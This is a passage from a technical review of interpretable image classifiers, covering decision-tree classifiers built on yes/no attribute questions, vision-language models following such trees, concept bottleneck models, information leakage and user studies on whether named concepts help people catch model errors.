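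*Learning Taxonomic Trees with Hierarchical Representation Regularization for Large Multimodal Models* (2026) gives a real example of this, in which models classify plants and animals at six levels, from broad groups to narrow ones. After fine-tuning, the small open model LLaVA-OV-1.5-4B got 61.7% of the levels right but got all six right only 5.75% of the time. This is close to the 5.5% expected if the six answers were independent.

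A tree can still reach the right class after a wrong answer if that class appears at several leaves. RDTC's class predictor can give the same species at the end of many different paths, so two photographs of one species may get different answers about the wings and still be classified as the same species.

Tolerating any single wrong answer requires longer paths, because each species needs one leaf for the path with no mistakes and another for each possible mistake. With 11 questions, that makes 12 leaves per species, or 2,400 for the 200 species in CUB, but 11 yes/no questions allow only 2,048 paths. Twelve questions are enough. If each answer has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance of at most one mistake in 12 answers is 88%, compared with a 66% chance of getting eight out of eight right. Longer paths can therefore be more accurate, although they take more work to read.

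### Can a general-purpose model follow a tree?

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and replies in text. It can answer questions about a bird without any training on bird attributes, so in principle it could follow a tree that someone else wrote. Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026), in *MYOPIA*, tried this with three models. A language model wrote a tree for each of four image collections, and people corrected the trees. At every node, the vision-language model received the image again and answered one question. For comparison, the same model also chose directly from the full list of classes.

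| Images | GPT-4o, direct / tree | Qwen-VL Max, direct / tree | LLaMA-3.2 11B, direct / tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 71.1 / 57.7 | 47.1 / 24.6 | 37.1 / 33.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 91.5 / 34.6 | 94.4 / 29.3 | 59.3 / 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.9 / 76.0 | 77.6 / 56.6 | 36.7 / 16.4 |
| Everyday objects (MSCOCO) | 72.8 / 46.7 | 74.8 / 39.7 | 23.8 / 3.7 |

The tree was less accurate than direct prompting in all 12 pairs, by 3.9 to 65.1 points, but the gap depends on how the direct question is worded. Mesabah and colleagues tried ten wordings on the traffic signs, and these results use the one that worked best for all three models. Across the wordings that covered every image, direct prompting averaged 16.6% for LLaMA, half its score with the tree, and 59.7% for GPT-4o, only 2 points above its score with the tree. On CIFAR-10, direct prompting still averaged higher than the tree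 for every model. The evidence that the tree lowers accuracy is therefore firm for CIFAR-10 but weak for traffic signs.

Part of the problem is visual recognition rather than knowledge of the classes. Mesabah and colleagues asked the models the questions on each class's path in two ways, once with only the class name and once with only the picture. Accuracy was lower with the picture by an average of 9.5 points for GPT-4o, 13.8 for Qwen and 12.6 for LLaMA. On CIFAR-10, LLaMA answered every question correctly from the name but only 57.7% from the picture.

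In an earlier study by much the same group, *Decomposing Visual Classification* (Elmansoury, Mesabah and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o answered 98.2% of the traffic-sign questions correctly from the sign's name. *MYOPIA* reports 79.6%, so the models' knowledge of the tree was less complete than the earlier result suggested. Some of the errors in *MYOPIA* arise because certain names, such as those of the arrow signs, don't fully determine what the sign looks like.

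The errors then compound. On traffic signs, the three models together got 86.7% of the first decisions right. Among images still on the correct path, they got 75.3%, 76.3% and 87.0% right at the next three levels. The product of these four rates is 43%. Overall accuracy was 38.5%, but paths varied in length and the scoring program couldn't match some replies to an answer. A more forgiving program raised accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 points across the four collections, so these unmatched replies explain only a small part of the gap.

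RDTC avoids several of these difficulties. Its attribute model trains on the questions it will answer, and the tree model learns to leave out questions that get unreliable answers. In *MYOPIA*, one model generated the questions and another answered them without training on the task. Each class also had exactly one leaf, so any wrong answer led to the wrong class.

The trees in *MYOPIA* suggest why it helps to learn questions and answers together. Nodes that divided the remaining classes evenly averaged 81.6% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for nodes that divided them unevenly. The association is weak and comes from only four trees. Still, an even split has the highest information gain if every answer is correct, so a method that selects questions only by how they split the classes may choose ones that are harder to answer from the picture. RDTC's loss includes the effect of wrong answers because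 RDTC predicts the class from the attribute model's own answers.

Extra questions also add little computation for RDTC, because it computes all its attribute answers in one pass over the image. The vision-language models needed a new call for every node, which came to 2.5 to 6.3 times as many calls as direct prompting.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are better at interpreting images. On *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), which tests weaknesses of models that handle images and text, GPT-5 scored between 42% and 71% in three categories, and GPT-5.5 between 56% and 85%. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B became substantially better at sorting images into nested categories after it was trained to reason through the levels. Neither result involves a series of yes/no questions, so the size of the gap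 for current models is still unknown. Because errors compound, these models would need to answer each question very accurately. On a path of eight questions with one leaf per class, even 99% accuracy per answer would put 8% of the images in the wrong class.

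## Do the named answers mean what they say?

aRDTC's accuracy shows that its yes/no answers contain enough information to identify a bird, but not that the answer called "black wings" depends on the wings.

### What people thought of the attributes

Alaniz and colleagues asked people to compare attributes from three models: aRDTC, the classical tree on predicted attributes, and the linear model that uses all 312 attributes at once. Participants saw a CUB photograph with two sets of three attributes, one set from each of two models. They picked the set that matched the picture better or called the two equal. The study used 600 photographs, which gave 200 comparisons for each pair of models.

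Participants preferred aRDTC's attributes to the linear model's in 48% of comparisons and the linear model's in 17%. The classical tree did about as well against the linear model, with 46.5% to 21%. When the two trees were compared, participants chose aRDTC 29% of the time and the classical tree 26.5%, and called the other 44.5% equal. A fair coin tossed 111 times would split at least as unevenly as those 58 and 53 choices about 70% of the time. Participants therefore favoured both trees over the linear model, but the study gives no real reason to prefer aRDTC to a classical tree.

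Some of the linear model's deficit may come from how the researchers chose its attributes. They chose the three attributes with the largest weights for the predicted species, so every photograph assigned to that species got the same three. For aRDTC, they chose the attributes that had changed the class probabilities most.

Participants also judged only whether the attributes fit the picture and didn't have to catch the model's mistakes. A network that recognised a cardinal and then listed the usual attributes of cardinals would do well in this study.

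### Can a reader spot a wrong answer?

Alaniz and Akata had made a stronger claim for the 2019 version. They measured how often its answers agreed with human labels, separating the images it classified correctly from the rest. The third dataset in their test, aPY, has 64 attributes.

| Images | AWA2 | aPY | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 97.2% | 89.6% | 75.3% |
| Classified incorrectly | 84.0% | 74.4% | 71.5% |

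They concluded that users could identify wrong predictions because the explanations contain more flaws when the model is wrong. This is plausible for AWA2. At these rates, a path of eight answers would have about 0.2 disagreements when the class is right and 1.3 when it is wrong. On CUB the numbers would be 2.0 and 2.3, so a reader would find about two disagreements in either case.

Even the AWA2 result probably overstates what a reader could notice. The formula compares each answer with the label for the image's true class, which the reader doesn't know. An image is usually misclassified because some of its answers differ from the usual ones for its true class, so lower agreement on misclassified images is partly built into the measure.

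### Three mistakes

Alaniz and colleagues traced individual errors through the tree. Two photographs of green kingfishers get the same first four answers, and the fifth question is whether the bird has black wings. In one photograph, the bird is flying and its black wings aren't visible. The answer for that photograph is no, and the model classifies the bird as a belted kingfisher, a closely related species without black wings.

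In another case, the model mistook a Baltimore oriole for a prothonotary warbler because it answered that the bird had no black crown. The bird was female, and only males have the crown, so the answer was right about the picture even though it didn't match the species label.

The third error is a white tiger from AWA2. It gets the same answers as an ordinary tiger until the last question, which is about stripes. The model predicts no stripes and classifies the image as a lion. It's unclear whether the stripes prediction was a mistake. In their supplement, Alaniz and colleagues write that the model "wrongly predicts" the lack of stripes, but say in the caption that the white tiger has none.

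In all three cases, the path identifies the answer that changed the result, which a heat map can't do. Someone who knows that the kingfisher's wings are black can switch that answer and follow the other branch. However, the path doesn't show why the attribute model answered no. It would be the same whether the model detected no black wings in the picture or classified the bird as a belted kingfisher from its general appearance and gave the answer associated with that species.

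### Recognise first, describe afterwards?

The main objection to the named answers is that the attribute model may do the second of these things routinely. The argument has four premises:

1. All photographs of a species share one list of correct answers.
2. A network that recognises the species can get every answer right by reciting that list, without examining any particular part of the bird.
3. The attribute model has the means to recognise species. In the 2019 version, its image features came from a network that Alaniz and Akata had already trained to name the classes.
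4. Neither part of the loss penalises reciting. The attribute error is lowest when the answers match the species' list, even if the photograph shows something else.

If the attribute model recognizes the class first and then gives the attributes typical of that class, the path through the tree still determines the prediction, because the tree model receives only the answers. But a reader would think the network identified a green kingfisher from its black wings, when it answered "black wings" because it had already recognized a green kingfisher.

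Scoring against the labels can even penalise a correct description of the photograph. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 of CUB's attributes and found that when a species' list included one of them, the annotators had marked it on only 57.5% of the individual photographs.

On AWA2, the tree's first question is whether the animal eats meat, and later questions are whether it hunts and whether it stalks its prey. A photograph of a resting tiger shows none of this, so the network has to recognise the kind of animal, or at least features that go with it. Alaniz and Akata noted that one could restrict the vocabulary to visual attributes.

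The premises show that reciting is possible and that training doesn't discourage it, but not that the network does it. To find out, researchers have to check which part of the picture an answer depends on, or use pictures in which the attribute doesn't match the species.

### Tests on concept bottleneck models

Most such tests concern a close relative of aRDTC, the classifiers described in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). In these, one network, g, predicts concepts from a picture, and another, f, predicts the class from those concepts alone. The two networks can be trained independently, one after the other, or jointly. aRDTC also predicts the class from concepts alone, but it checks them one at a time and passes on only a yes or no for each.

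In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues drew heat maps for individual concepts in models trained on CUB. The map for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the map for leg colour missed the leg. This happened with both joint and independent training. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) confirmed that the concepts didn't correspond to distinct regions. These results suggest that the networks don't base their answers on the parts those answers name, but the evidence comes from post-hoc heat maps, which have their own problems. Margeloiu and colleagues warned that existing methods may be unsuited to the task.

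SUB changes the bird in the picture instead of using heat maps. Bader and colleagues, including Alaniz and Akata, used an image generator to make 38,400 pictures of known species with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A generator given only this description tends to draw an ordinary blue jay, so they had it draw a second bird at the same time, one that could easily have the new attribute. They tied the two drawings together at the start and gradually let them separate. An automatic check and human reviewers then removed the failures.

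If a model uses the crown, it should detect yellow and no longer detect blue. The last column below is the mean of the two scores, so a model can't do well by answering no to everything.

| Who answers | Reports the new attribute | Doesn't report the old one | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random yes/no | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Concept bottleneck, independent training | 40.8 | 51.6 | 46.2 |
| Concept bottleneck, joint training | 34.3 | 54.0 | 44.2 |
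| Concept bottleneck, independent, labels per image | 32.8 | 73.6 | 53.2 |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7 | 87.2 | 66.5 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 95.4 |

On ordinary CUB photographs, the two models with class-level labels got about 96% of the same attributes right. On the altered birds, they did worse than random guessing and still reported the old attribute in nearly half the pictures. This is what one would expect if the models recognise the species and then output the attributes listed for it. Labels for individual photographs helped only a little. The concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers, did better but still missed more than half of the new attributes.

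Vision-language models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. When asked to choose among an attribute's possible values, such as crown colours, the best model picked the new value 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for random choice and 92.4% for people. This fits the gap in *MYOPIA* between answering questions from a class's name and answering them from its picture.

Bader and colleagues didn't test aRDTC, but its attribute model learns from class-level labels for the same birds. Limiting the model's answers to yes or no doesn't help if it infers them from the species. I therefore expect aRDTC to fail in a similar way, though how badly is unknown.

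### Can an answer carry more than its name?

Leakage is a different problem, in which an answer carries information about the class that its name doesn't express. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the class, c the true attribute labels, ĉ the model's attribute predictions and H the entropy. The result is how much information, in bits, the predictions add about the class when the true labels are already known.

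If four species are equally common and two have black wings, the true label leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species. A model might pass on its probability of "black wings", which is 0.9 and 0.7 for the black-winged species and 0.3 and 0.1 for the others. The exact number identifies the species, so the leakage is 1 bit. If the model rounds these numbers to yes, yes, no and no, its answers match the true label and the leakage is zero.

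Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found a case of this with handwritten digits. Their two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", but the pictures included no fours or fives, so the concepts should have been useless. Yet a second network, trained separately from the one that predicted the concepts, used their probabilities to tell odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

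The hard answers in aRDTC prevent this, but a wrong answer can still lower the joint training loss. Suppose two equally common species remain and both have the label "black wings". If the model answers yes for both, the class error stays at 0.693. But if it lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.49 for one species, the rounded answer becomes no, and the "black wings" question separates two species that both have black wings. With λ = 0.2, the loss for that round falls from 0.55 to about 0.07, because the wrong answer adds little to the loss and the class error disappears. This helps only when no correctly answered question separates the species as well, and Alaniz and colleagues didn't report how often it happens.

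Joint training does have this effect when models pass on numbers. Margeloiu and colleagues predicted the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays using one medical concept at a time. The typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept, when they used the concept's true value, but only 0.44 to 0.50 when they used a jointly trained model's value for it. The model's value must therefore have carried information about the knee beyond the concept itself.

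Leakage and reciting need different remedies. On CUB, c is the species' attribute list, so a model that recites the list perfectly has ĉ = c and zero leakage. A model can therefore pass every leakage test even if it predicts wing attributes without using the part of the image that shows the wings.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy for the leakage that comes from joint training. A fixed multimodal model describes each picture in several captions, a program removes the class names, and a separate classifier sees only the remaining text. Training the classifier therefore can't change the captions. But the captioning model could still recognise a blue jay and write "blue crown" from learned association rather than from what the picture shows, and removing the words "blue jay" wouldn't prevent that.

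Ragkousis and Parbhoo instead make leakage visible. They first build a tree from hard concepts, then extend a branch with probabilities only where the probabilities improve the split, so a reader can see which decisions rely on the extra information.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that a model needs some leakage when its concepts don't fully determine the class. With only 22 concepts for CUB, a model without leakage reached 47.6% accuracy, while one with 500 additional unnamed numbers reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information stays separate from the part that a user can correct.

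This is a good argument for models with a separate channel, but aRDTC has none. Any extra information would have to be encoded in the named answers, making the names misleading. The measures in the argument also don't rule out reciting, since a model that recites would predict class-level labels very well.

### Answers without names

With λ = 0, the questions have no names, and people interpret them afterwards from how the tree splits the classes. On CIFAR-10, the first question in RDTC's tree separates animals from vehicles, and a later one separates cars and trucks from ships and aeroplanes. Alaniz and colleagues describe the cars and trucks as motor vehicles, but "has wheels" or "isn't surrounded by blue" might fit the split as well.

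Alaniz and Akata tested whether such answers mean anything beyond the original task. They used the answers to describe classes that a second classifier had not seen in training, and measured how well it recognised those classes.

| Description of the new classes | AWA2 | aPY | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors learned from Wikipedia | 41.0 | 34.6 | 25.9 |
| Answers learned without names | 54.1 | 36.0 | 43.6 |
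| Human attributes | 66.2 | 38.0 | 47.6 |

The learned answers beat the word vectors on all three collections and came close to the human attributes on two. But they had an advantage because Alaniz and Akata averaged each class's answers over its images, while the word vectors came from text alone.

The test shows that the answers capture visual properties shared between classes, but not that a person can name those properties. Answers can be useful without corresponding to anything a person would recognise. Mahinpei and colleagues divided digit images by 100 meaningless random rules, and the resulting yes/no values still predicted whether a digit was even with 78% accuracy.

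### Do named concepts help people decide?

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested concept bottleneck models with 705 people. In one study, participants decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. They were right 73% of the time without help, 79% when they saw the model's prediction, and 82% when they also saw its six concepts. Those who could also change the concepts scored 83%. The concepts significantly improved accuracy compared with no help, but not compared with the prediction alone.

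About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Excluding them, the group's accuracy was 86%, significantly above the 79% for the prediction alone, although those who changed concepts may have been more motivated. Participants changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and only 5% of those it got right, so they could often tell which ones were wrong.

In the other study, participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its prediction. This is the best evidence here for Alaniz and Akata's idea that readable answers help people catch mistakes. But seeing the concepts didn't significantly improve overall accuracy over seeing the prediction alone.

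For the sparrow study, Bogani and colleagues chose photographs that showed all six concepts, and they checked the labels by hand. Their participants could therefore check each concept against the picture, which a reader of aRDTC's path often can't do.
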